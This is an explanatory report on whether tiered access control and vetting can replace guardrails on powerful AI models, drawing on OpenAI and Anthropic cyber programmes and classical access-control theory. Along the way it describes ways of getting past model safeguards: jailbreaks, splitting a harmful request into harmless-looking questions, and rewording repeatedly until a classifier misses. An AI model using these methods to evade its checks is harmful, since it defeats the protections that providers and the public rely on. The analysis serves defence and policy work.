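# Can access to powerful AI models be controlled reliably for customers worldwide?

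## What access control and guardrails are, and what is in dispute

In computing, access control means deciding which identified customers may use a system or one of its capabilities, and enforcing that decision. Banks, hospitals and cloud-computing firms have relied on it for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models now apply it to their models. Customers who prove their identity and purpose can get access to models, or capabilities of models, that the companies withhold from the public.

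Unlike access control, guardrails limit harm by acting on the content of a request or an answer, regardless of who the customer is. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside it, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers.

Companies need such measures because many of a model's abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The usual example is finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair a system and the people who break into it. The dispute is over whether access control can prevent misuse without guardrails when the customers live in many countries, some of them rivals.

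### From account to answer

A hosted model runs on computers owned by its provider (the company that serves it to customers) or by a cloud platform through which the provider sells it, and customers never hold a copy. To use the model, a business opens an account, creates a project within it and generates a key for that project. The key is a long secret string that the business's software includes in every request, along with the name of the model to use.

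When the request arrives, the provider's servers check the key to establish that the user is who they claim to be (authentication). They then decide what the user may do (authorization) by looking up which models and abilities the project may use. The model produces an answer only after both checks. Chat users sign in with a password or a security device instead of a key, and the servers make the same two checks.

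The most restricted models add more checks to the same process. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists them on the help page for Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity work, which gives vetted customers access that the public cannot have. To use OpenAI's strongest cyber model, the customer's organization must be approved for that specific model. An owner of the organization must switch on access for a chosen project, and the software must use that project's key and connect from a network address on an agreed list. Naming the model in a request without meeting these conditions does not give access to it.

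A credential is a proof of identity, affiliation or permission, such as a key or a verified professional licence. A key proves only that its user possesses it, so a server that checks nothing else cannot distinguish the employee who created the key from a thief who copied it.

Vetting is the provider's check of a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before granting access. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, vets security professionals through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations must also supply their legal name, address and business registration number. The precedent is the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks must make on their clients' identity and ownership. The security practitioner Helton compares the two step by step in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered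 Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In Helton's comparison, a bank learns a customer's normal activity so that it can spot abnormal activity, and Anthropic's program flags and rejects commands that look malicious. Rejecting commands is a check on content, so the comparison with banking does not by itself favour either side.

All of these controls depend on the provider hosting the model. Some developers instead publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines without an account or key, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer can take the file down but cannot recall the copies. When a provider hosts the model, it can disable a key or withdraw a permission, and the next request fails. The customer still keeps any answers already received, such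 as working attack code.

### One request, two senders

In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular library for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server remotely. Suppose a bank's security team asks a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to confirm that the bank's fix works. A criminal sends the same words, hoping to find a bank that has not fixed the flaw.

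Guardrails act on the wording of a request, and the bank's team and the criminal use the same wording. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that, under the default safeguards, either a safety system flags the chat containing this request, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers defensive help, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. The bank's team therefore gets the same refusal as the criminal, while looser guardrails would have given both of them the exploit.

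*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls the two errors over-refusal and under-refusal, and argues that analyzing content alone cannot avoid both. A model can try to infer the sender's purpose from the conversation, but a criminal can falsely claim to work for a bank. A criminal can also split a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions that a guardrail would let through.

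Access control determines what a model will do based on the account making the request. Once the bank's team has passed vetting, GPT‑5.5 responds to the same request with the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable test server and a file of instructions, as OpenAI also shows. The criminal's account has no approval, so the model still refuses him. But if he passes vetting using a false company, or buys a key from someone at the bank, he gets the same access as the bank.

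The same demonstration includes a follow-up request to test the exploit on a live website. GPT‑5.5 declined even for vetted customers. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive version for customers who have passed stronger verification, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a practice server. Neither the wording of the request nor the approval of the account shows whether the sender owns the website. OpenAI partly accepts this point, writing that wider access requires stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

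If every check works as its designers intend, the first request ends as follows.

| Arrangement | Bank's security team | Criminal with an ordinary account | Criminal using an approved account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict guardrails, no vetting | Refusal | Refusal | Does not arise |
| Loose guardrails, no vetting | Exploit | Exploit | Does not arise |
| Access control alone | Exploit | No access to the model | Exploit |
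| Access control, with guardrails that vary by tier | Exploit | Refusal | Exploit, but refusal of whatever the guardrails block in every tier |

### Two meanings of "without guardrails"

People who argue about access control "without guardrails" may mean either of two arrangements, and evidence about one does not settle the dispute about the other.

In the milder arrangement, vetted customers get an unguarded model while the public gets a guarded one or no access. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it began selling one underlying model under two names. In the public version, Claude Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had any such handover, whether justified or mistaken.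 The other version, Claude Mythos 5, is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and has the cyber safeguards lifted.

Customers who have some safeguards lifted are still subject to others. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers but keep the cyber ones. Its vetting programme prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and Anthropic warns approved customers that classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

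OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much protection can come from refusals trained into the model itself. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its system-level safeguards on, and 2.0% for vetted customers in the lower tier, for whom OpenAI says it removes those safeguards. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and to do specialized security work better, completed 95.0%. Removing the system-level safeguards therefore changed almost nothing on these requests, because the trained refusals remained. OpenAI ran the test itself and included only the most sensitive kinds of work, so the results don't show how much the system-level safeguards hinder defenders in their everyday work.

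In the stricter arrangement, no tier has content checks, so only vetting, keys and contract terms limit what admitted customers do. The provider also could not read traffic for signs of misuse, since that is a content check too, and could monitor only facts such as the number and origin of requests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic works this way in its cybersecurity programme. OpenAI says every Daybreak tier keeps some safeguards, and Anthropic by default retains the data of everyone it enrols so that it can monitor for misuse.

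Access control and guardrails overlap in Wybitul's proposal. It centres on access control, but a classifier has to recognise that an answer concerns, for example, dangerous viruses before the system can ask for a biosafety certificate. That classifier acts on content, so it counts as a guardrail even when it leads the system to demand a credential rather than refuse. Without the classifier, a provider could still decide which customers may use which model, but it would need another way to decide which subjects each customer may raise with a model that several groups share.

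### What "reliably" means

No system for managing customers is free of error. Whether one is reliable depends on four things that an outsider could in principle measure.

The false acceptance rate is the share of ineligible applicants who are admitted, and the false refusal rate is the share of eligible applicants who are turned away. Equal rates can produce very unequal numbers of errors. Suppose that 10,000 organizations apply, 100 of them are ineligible, and both rates are 5%. The provider would wrongly admit 5 organizations and wrongly turn away 495. Demanding more evidence from applicants will usually reduce false acceptances and increase false refusals. A provider's own records will tend to understate false acceptance, because rejected customers complain, while a criminal who has been admitted has good reason to keep quiet.

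Measuring either rate requires a rule about who is eligible, and eligibility depends on more than honesty. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the considerations: the kind of work an organization does, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, the legal environment it operates in, and who ultimately benefits. Anthropic weighs the risk that somebody could compel the organization to hand over its access, and takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest firm can therefore be ineligible because of where it is, and turning it away counts as a false refusal only if one thinks the rule is wrong.

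Speed of change matters because a government may impose sanctions, a customer may change hands, or a provider may withdraw an approval. It should be measured by how long a new rule takes to bind every customer it covers, and also by how many other customers are wrongly restricted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic paused two Claude models for all users in response to a White House directive against use by foreign nationals. Such a response stops access quickly but does very poorly at limiting how many people lose access unnecessarily.

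The last measure is whether access stays with those who were approved. Someone may steal an access key, an employee may share an account, or a customer may build a product that passes strangers' requests to the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or relay other people's requests through it, but vetting customers when they apply cannot establish whether they will comply.

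### Why the question became practical in 2026

When a company sold much the same model to everyone who paid, a vetting mistake did little harm, because the person wrongly admitted could have bought much the same model anyway. That changed when companies began to limit their strongest models to certain tiers of customers. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, and said it did not plan a general release. It later wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for one. In the meantime, Anthropic had to rely mainly on its choice of customers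 to prevent misuse. This is probably the closest a leading provider has come to relying on access control alone, although Anthropic never said the model had no trained refusals.

Anthropic soon expanded access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organizations by early June, with the new ones in 15 countries. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described selective access as a strategy the leading companies were converging on, and noted that it lets them earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly.

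Admitting even one wrong customer has since become more dangerous. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" on its scale of cybersecurity risk, to a small group of vetted customers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of its upper tier within weeks.

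Two positions have formed on whether providers can manage this.

One side holds that no company can reliably vet and manage customers across many countries, some of them rivals, unless the model also has guardrails. On this view, some people who should not have access will always get it, and only checking their requests can then limit the damage.

The other side holds that access control is established engineering, with known designs for identifying customers, granting them limited permissions and revoking them. On this view, a provider that applies these designs carefully can control who uses a model, and for what, without relying on guardrails.

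## The case that access control fails without guardrails

The argument that providers cannot manage customers worldwide without guardrails rests on five premises. Its supporters usually state them one at a time, so the version below is a reconstruction in its strongest form.

1. A customer's identity does not reveal what the customer intends to do.
2. Checks on identity and ownership are weaker in some countries than in others, and hostile applicants can choose where to apply.
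3. Access spreads after the provider grants it, because people steal, share and resell credentials.
4. Customers and governments want incompatible exclusions, so no single list of approved customers can satisfy them all.
5. Some harms are so severe that even a few false acceptances are too many.

On this view, a provider with customers in many countries cannot prevent serious misuse through access control alone, so the model also needs guardrails.

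### Who holds the premises

The claim about intent has the most support. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and for that reason blocks most cyber work on its public models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that enforce rules on how people use them, concedes that a device running a search for software flaws has "no way of knowing whether the intent is to repair or to exploit" them. But some credentials do carry information about purpose, such as the biosafety certificate in Wybitul's proposal. The claim is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, that identity is evidence of intent but not proof of it.

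The claim about countries is largely this report's reconstruction. Wybitul warns that some certifications are not available everywhere, but his concern is that honest researchers would lose access. The argument also has to assume that attackers will seek out the weakest checks. Suppose that vetting misses 0.5% of hostile applicants in one country and 10% in another. An attacker who can set up a company in either will choose the second, so the worldwide average understates the danger. The provider could refuse everyone from that country, but that would also turn away honest applicants.

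When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is evidence from one company on the day an order arrived, and a provider with time to prepare might not fail.

OpenAI's publications give some support to the concern that access becomes harder to control as it spreads. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) warns that malicious actors already use multiple models, accounts and platforms. It also describes OpenAI's plan to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as security vendors. OpenAI would depend partly on what those vendors know about their clients. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company may know less about who is making a request, and why,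 when it comes through another firm's platform.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites "the limitations of private-sector vetting against sophisticated adversaries" as a reason for having two people approve sensitive operations on a model's parameters. The quotation is about vetting a developer's own staff. A company usually knows less about its customers than about its employees, which suggests that vetting works even less well for customers, though the standard does not draw that conclusion.

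Governments have already made conflicting demands. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was restricting a new model at the Trump administration's request, and that Anthropic had the administration's approval for a limited release. Other countries want assurance that nobody will switch off their access. Rediff's *Why AI Models Need 'Extra Care' For Security And Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, described such assurance in December as part of AI sovereignty, but also supported export controls on the most advanced technology. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have, though it also sees reasonable arguments for tiered access.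 None of these sources concludes that conflicting demands make access control unworkable, so that step in the argument is also a reconstruction.

The claim about severe harm is based on the restricted models' abilities. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic does not say how many wrongly admitted customers would be too many. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* questions whether the danger is so exceptional, citing a UK group's finding that OpenAI's latest public model was just as powerful as Mythos. If that is right, it makes little difference to an attacker whether Anthropic admits or refuses them.

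The harm from a vetting error therefore depends on how far the restricted model exceeds what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic similarly proposes scoring techniques that bypass safeguards partly by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to become available worldwide, so the premise may no longer hold for a model a year after its release.

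### Which premises the conclusion needs

Any one of the first three premises is enough to show that some hostile people will obtain working access. The argument also needs the claim about severe harm, because a provider can tolerate a few bad customers if none of them can do much damage.

Fear of prosecution might stop some of the people who get past access controls, but the argument also rests on the unstated assumption that only guardrails would. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. Deterrence works best when the customer lives where the police will act on that record. It works much less well against groups that a rival government shelters or employs, which a provider with customers worldwide has to consider.

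The argument is stronger without the claim that governments demand incompatible exclusions. Governments would disagree about who should have access even if vetting were perfect, and guardrails do not settle that disagreement. The US directive of June 2026 covered Claude Fable 5 even though Anthropic had released it with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. Conflicting demands show that access control cannot satisfy everyone, which is a different failing from letting attackers in.

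### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the claim is that no system for managing customers worldwide can work without guardrails, however well the provider runs it. The weak version is that vetting currently makes too many errors to be the only protection for a highly capable model.

The premises show that the error rate is above zero, but this does not establish the strong version, which is true only if the rate exceeds the tolerable level for every dangerous model and every group of customers. The risk also depends on the programme's size. If vetting misses 1% of hostile applicants, a programme that attracts 10 of them will admit 0.1 on average, and one that attracts 1,000 will admit 10. A provider that serves a few dozen organizations it knows well may therefore have an acceptable risk even if a mass-market service with the same vetting does not.

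Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI holds the strong version. OpenAI comes closest to its wording when it objects to choosing customers by hand, saying that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It then proposes more automated verification, and states that more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting and monitoring. This principle treats vetting as a partial substitute for guardrails, which makes sense only if vetting can work.

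Anthropic's practice also supports this argument. Its highest tier, for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, has the fewest cybersecurity blocks, but the company admits only a limited group and reviews each applicant with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which advocates giving defenders better access than attackers, lists monitoring and controls on what the model can do, as well as identity checks, as the technical infrastructure for such schemes.

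The weak version of the claim is therefore the one worth testing. Whether it is true depends on error rates, the number of attackers who apply, and the harm each could do.

### The arithmetic of two layers

The case for adding guardrails to vetting relies on a principle that Anthropic calls "defense in depth", which holds that each safety mechanism is imperfect but several together make a model very difficult to misuse. Anthropic applies the principle to trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. The same reasoning applies to vetting, although Anthropic does not claim that access control is infeasible.

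Suppose, for illustration, that vetting misses 1% of hostile applicants and guardrails miss 5% of harmful requests. If 2,000 hostile people apply, vetting admits 20 of them. If each of the 20 sends one harmful request, on average one of them gets an answer. That is 0.05% of the hostile applicants (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), compared with 1% for vetting alone.

That calculation is correct only if each attacker tries once and attackers who get past vetting are no more likely than others to get past the guardrails.

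Attackers will usually try more than once. If each rewording of a request has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who has gained access and makes *n* attempts gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 attempts and 99% after 100. The attacker may also apply repeatedly under different names. If each application has an independent 1% chance of passing, and the attacker makes *n* requests from every account that passes, the chance of at least one success across *k* applications is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ))ᵏ.

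| Applications by one attacker | 1 request per account | 20 requests per account | 100 requests per account | No guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.64% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 47% | 63% | 63% |

With 100 requests per account, the guardrails make almost no difference. Blocking harmful requests mostly just delays a sender who can keep trying.

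This changes if each blocked request leads the provider to close the account with probability *c*. The attacker's chance of getting an answer before losing the account is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*c*). If *c* is 20%, the chance is 21%, and the combined rate for one application is 0.21%. If the provider closes the account after every blocked request, the combined rate returns to 0.05%. Vetting makes closure effective because the attacker has to pass it again to get another account, and guardrails give the provider a reason to look at the account.

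Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar combination. The company monitors use to detect and shut down successful attacks, and requires 30-day retention of customer data for this purpose. It also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A single block is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and closing accounts on that basis would punish many honest customers.

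The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a state-backed group that can build a convincing fake company probably has people who can trick a classifier. If half of its harmful requests succeed, the combined rate for one attempt rises to 0.5%, ten times the original figure.

Providers also loosen guardrails for approved customers, which weakens the second layer. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of 10 challenges involving multistage cyber operations. The safeguards for unvetted users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for the lowest tier of the vetting programme blocked 46, and the other four attempts succeeded. Those for the middle tier blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

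On these figures, the lowest tier's guardrails would miss 8% of attempts by a wrongly admitted attacker, for a combined rate of 0.08%. The middle tier's guardrails would block none of this kind of work, so the combined rate would stay at 1%, although the model would still fail about a third of the tasks. Ten challenges are a small sample, and Anthropic designed the middle tier to allow simulated attacks. Even so, the test shows why nobody should multiply the error rate of vetting by that of the public model's guardrails.

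### The objection that guardrails fail too

Some attackers get past guardrails, just as some get past vetting. Techniques for bypassing guardrails are called jailbreaks, and Anthropic suspects that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Anyone who rejects vetting because it sometimes fails would seemingly have to reject guardrails too.

The reply is that even imperfect guardrails are enough if they make vetting errors less harmful by limiting what a wrongly admitted customer can do. Anthropic aims to make each jailbreak either narrow, unlocking only a specific behaviour, or very difficult to produce.

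Suppose an attack requires five different harmful answers, and the attacker has a 21% chance of getting each one before the provider closes the account. If every answer needs its own jailbreak, the attacker has about a 0.04% chance of getting all five. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would raise this to 21%, because one success would unlock all five answers. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it had said that someone would probably find one eventually.

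A model can reliably refuse harmful requests only where they differ from legitimate ones. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious webpage or attachment. The model that writes the email never receives the page or attachment, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

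Guardrails therefore protect most against acts that no approved customer needs help with. In the middle tier of Anthropic's programme, for example, they still block attempts to deploy ransomware. They protect much less against an approved tester who attacks a company without its permission.

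## The case that access control is established engineering

People who defend access control argue that AI providers don't have to invent it. Since people began sharing computers, engineers have had to record who may do what, check each request against that record, and update it when someone leaves. On this view, a hosted model is another shared resource, and its provider can adopt designs that operating systems and cloud platforms have used for decades.

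### The classical designs

The oldest of these designs is the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson developed around 1970. It is a table with a row for every subject (a person or program that makes requests) and a column for every object (a file or service that needs protection). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. For a model provider, the subjects are customers and the objects are models.

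| | Public model | Cyber model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's security team | Use | Use, develop exploits | None |
| University virology lab | Use | None | Use |
| Member of the public | Use | None | None |

The server decides a request by finding the cell for that customer and model and checking whether it contains the requested right. Most cells in a large matrix are empty, so computers usually store only the filled ones. An access control list stores a column, which shows everyone who may use the cyber model. A capability list stores a row, which shows everything the bank may use.

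In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for designing access control systems. The best known, least privilege, is that each user and program should have only the rights its job requires. If a bank's testers have no access to a biology model, a thief who steals their key has none either. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing every request that no rule permits. They also advised checking every request rather than only the first, which lets a provider cut off a customer in the middle of a job.

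A provider that set 30 permissions individually for each of 2,000 customers would have 60,000 settings to maintain. Role-based access control, which Ravi Sandhu and colleagues formalized in 1996, attaches permissions to roles and assigns users to those roles. With six roles, the provider maintains at most 180 role permissions and 2,000 assignments of customers to roles. Constraints can stop one person from holding two roles that should stay separate, such as requesting access and approving it. The tiers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes are roles in this sense.

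A role does not by itself take account of facts that change, such as the date or the customer's location. Attribute-based access control does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described it in 2014 in its Special Publication 800-162. A rule refers to attributes of the user, the object, the action and the circumstances, and the server evaluates it when the request arrives. A rule for a restricted model might read:

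```
PERMIT exploit development on the cyber model
IF    employer  is on the list of verified organizations
AND   country   is on the list of approved countries
AND   purpose   is "testing the employer's own systems"
AND   today     is no later than the approval's expiry date
OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

Suppose that an engineer at a German bank sends a request on 7 October 2026, and the bank's approval runs until 31 December.

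1. The server authenticates the engineer's key and holds the request.
2. It looks up the engineer's employer, the employer's country, the approved purpose and the expiry date.
3. It compares these with the rule. All four conditions are met, so it passes the request to the model.
4. It records the decision in a log.

On 1 January 2027 the same request fails, although nobody has done anything to withdraw access.

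The second step is the difficult one. The purpose on file is the one the bank gave when it applied, and the rule does not compare it with the engineer's request. "Country" could mean where the bank is registered, where the engineer is, or the engineer's nationality. The US directive of June 2026 made nationality the condition. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality, so a rule that refuses access whenever an attribute is missing would have shut out everyone, as the company's pause did.

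Access rules can also depend on what a customer has already seen. Under the Brewer-Nash model, for example, a consultant who has read one firm's secrets cannot read its competitors' secrets.

Logging and revocation complete the design. If every log entry records the account, network address, model, time and whether access was granted, a provider can detect that one key is being used on two continents without reading any conversations. After an incident, the provider can look up which models the customer used and when. To revoke access, the provider deletes the right from the matrix or lets the approval expire. The next request then fails, as long as the server handling it has the updated record.

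### Zanzibar and the evidence on scale

Keeping that record up to date is harder when the servers are spread around the world. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google did it for services including Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and its cloud business.

Zanzibar stores each permission as a short statement that a user or group has a certain relation, such as "viewer" or "editor", to an object. An AI provider could store "members of the bank's security team are users of the cyber model" in the same form. Groups can contain other groups, so Zanzibar may have to check that an engineer belongs to a team, that the team belongs to the bank, and that the bank is allowed to use the model.

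| Measure | Zanzibar, as Pang and colleagues reported it |
|---|---|
| Permissions stored | More than 2 trillion, taking up close to 100 terabytes |
| Locations holding a full copy | More than 30 |
| Servers | More than 10,000 |
| Authorization checks at peak | About 4.2 million per second |
| Response time | Under 10 milliseconds for 95% of checks |
| Availability | Above 99.999% over three years |

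An AI provider would need far fewer entries than Google stored. One million customer organizations with 100 permissions each would require 100 million, or one for every 20,000 of Google's.

Google measured its own system, but Pang and colleagues explain that they timed responses on the servers, using live traffic. At peak response times in a sample week in December 2018, 95% of ordinary checks took about 11 milliseconds or less, slightly above the headline figure, and one in a thousand took 93 milliseconds or more. Checks that needed permissions less than 10 seconds old were slower, because they often had to contact another region. Either delay would be trivial for a model that takes several seconds to answer.

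To measure Zanzibar's availability, Google replayed a sample of real requests and counted a check as successful if it received an answer within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds if it needed very recent data. The result amounts to less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. Availability doesn't measure how often the people with permission should have had it.

Pang and colleagues also deal with a flaw in revocation they call the "new enemy" problem. Alice might remove Bob from a shared folder and then ask Charlie to add new documents to it. If a distant server still has the old list of members, Bob can read the new documents. Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp that preserves the order of events. When Charlie saves a document, the application stores a token containing the time, and every later check on that document must use a list at least as recent as the token.

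A model provider faces the same problem if it expels a customer and then adds a stronger model to that customer's former tier. Zanzibar's method would keep an outdated access list from letting the expelled customer use the new model. Ordinary checks may still use a slightly outdated copy of the list, but an application can require all later checks to reflect a particular removal.

Zanzibar stores relations between users and objects, so it tests only part of the rule for the German bank. A provider would also have to check the country and expiry date. Comparing a date or searching a list of countries takes a computer very little time, so these checks are unlikely to limit a provider.

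### Can a designer prove that a right will never leak?

It is easy to check whether somebody has a right now, but harder to know whether somebody who lacks it could acquire it later through steps the rules allow. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can answer this second question.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command first checks whether certain cells of the matrix contain certain rights. If they do, it can add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and then uses an owner-only command to let Joe read it. Another command lets Sam take the right back.

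A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the matrix that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Some leaks are intended, as when a file's owner lets someone else read it. To find the unwanted ones, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the people the owner trusts from the matrix and then checking whether anyone else could still obtain the right.

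The proof uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues construct a matrix in which each subject stands for one square of the tape. The subject's rights over itself represent the symbol on that square and, if the machine is reading the square, the machine's state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that rewrites these rights. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine for every matrix and set of commands whether a right will leak.

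This result applies only to a method that would have to work for every conceivable system. Harrison and colleagues write that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they need to consider just restricted or individual cases.

The question can be answered in several restricted cases. Harrison and colleagues show that if every command performs only one operation, the shortest route to a leak takes at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, and *s* and *o* are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. For 3 rights, 4 subjects and 6 objects, that is 106 steps, so a computer can try every possibility and stop. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how difficult this case is to compute. Harrison and colleagues considered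 such systems too limited to be realistic. They also showed that the question can be answered if nobody can create new subjects or objects, although finding the answer may take impractically long.

According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year whose security a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that the question is undecidable whenever owners can share access as they choose. They give an algorithm that decides it for Graham and Denning's scheme, an early and influential one in which owners can grant, transfer and delete rights. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

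A model provider can avoid most of the difficulty by not letting customers pass on their access rights. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, the owner of an approved organization switches on access for its own projects. If no other command lets customers grant access, another organization can get it only with OpenAI's approval.

None of these proofs covers a stolen or shared key. If an approved engineer gives her key to a stranger, no command runs and no cell in the matrix changes, so the system still meets the theorem's definition of safe while the stranger uses the AI model.

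### Proposals for AI models

Wybitul applies the access matrix to subjects of conversation. Experts would divide a field into content categories and assign a credential to each. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the provider classifies it and looks up the user's credentials. If the classifier is confident and the credential is missing, the provider refuses and explains which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the provider might allow the answer but log it in more detail and review it.

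Attackers can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. To catch them, Wybitul would divide work with a dangerous pathogen into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and rate each one separately. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it lists the ingredients of certain weapons as well as the weapons themselves. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest researchers need.

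Wybitul estimates a one-time cost of under $2 per user for identity checks, although the price list he cites starts at $2. At that price, checking one million users would cost about $2 million, which a large provider could easily afford. The estimate covers only commercial identity checks. Confirming that a biosafety certificate is genuine or finding out who owns a company would cost more.

To gauge how much inconvenience the scheme would cause, Wybitul considered a crude version that requires verification for every query about pathogens, and estimated that it would affect 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymized conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, grouped by topic. He added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "immune" or "genom", excluding some false matches. A similar search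 for biology of any kind gave 2.98%. For comparison, he cites an existing classifier system that mistakenly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

The 0.85% is a rough guide. Fragments such as "neuro" and "cell" inflate the figure by matching many topics unrelated to pathogens. But the data leaves out business customers, who probably include a larger share of drug companies and laboratories. The figure is also a share of queries rather than of people. A virologist would need the credential for much of their work but would have to obtain it only once.

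Wybitul argues that access control can improve on a system that refuses too much, because the provider can ask for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. Honest users gain from this, but the effect on safety depends on how well the provider vets users, because a criminal with a false credential could now get an answer that the system would previously have refused.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) goes further and argues that content restrictions are fundamentally unsuited to biological design tools. These tools produce sequences for new proteins, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether the protein is dangerous. Comparing the sequence with known pathogens misses truly new designs. The paper proposes relying first on who the user is, in three tiers modelled on banks' controls against money laundering.

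- **Institutions vouch for researchers.** A scientist applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the scientist's identity, role and purpose. The provider decides which institutions to trust, by criteria such as whether they have a biosafety committee and how they have complied with rules in the past. More dangerous tools require stricter criteria.
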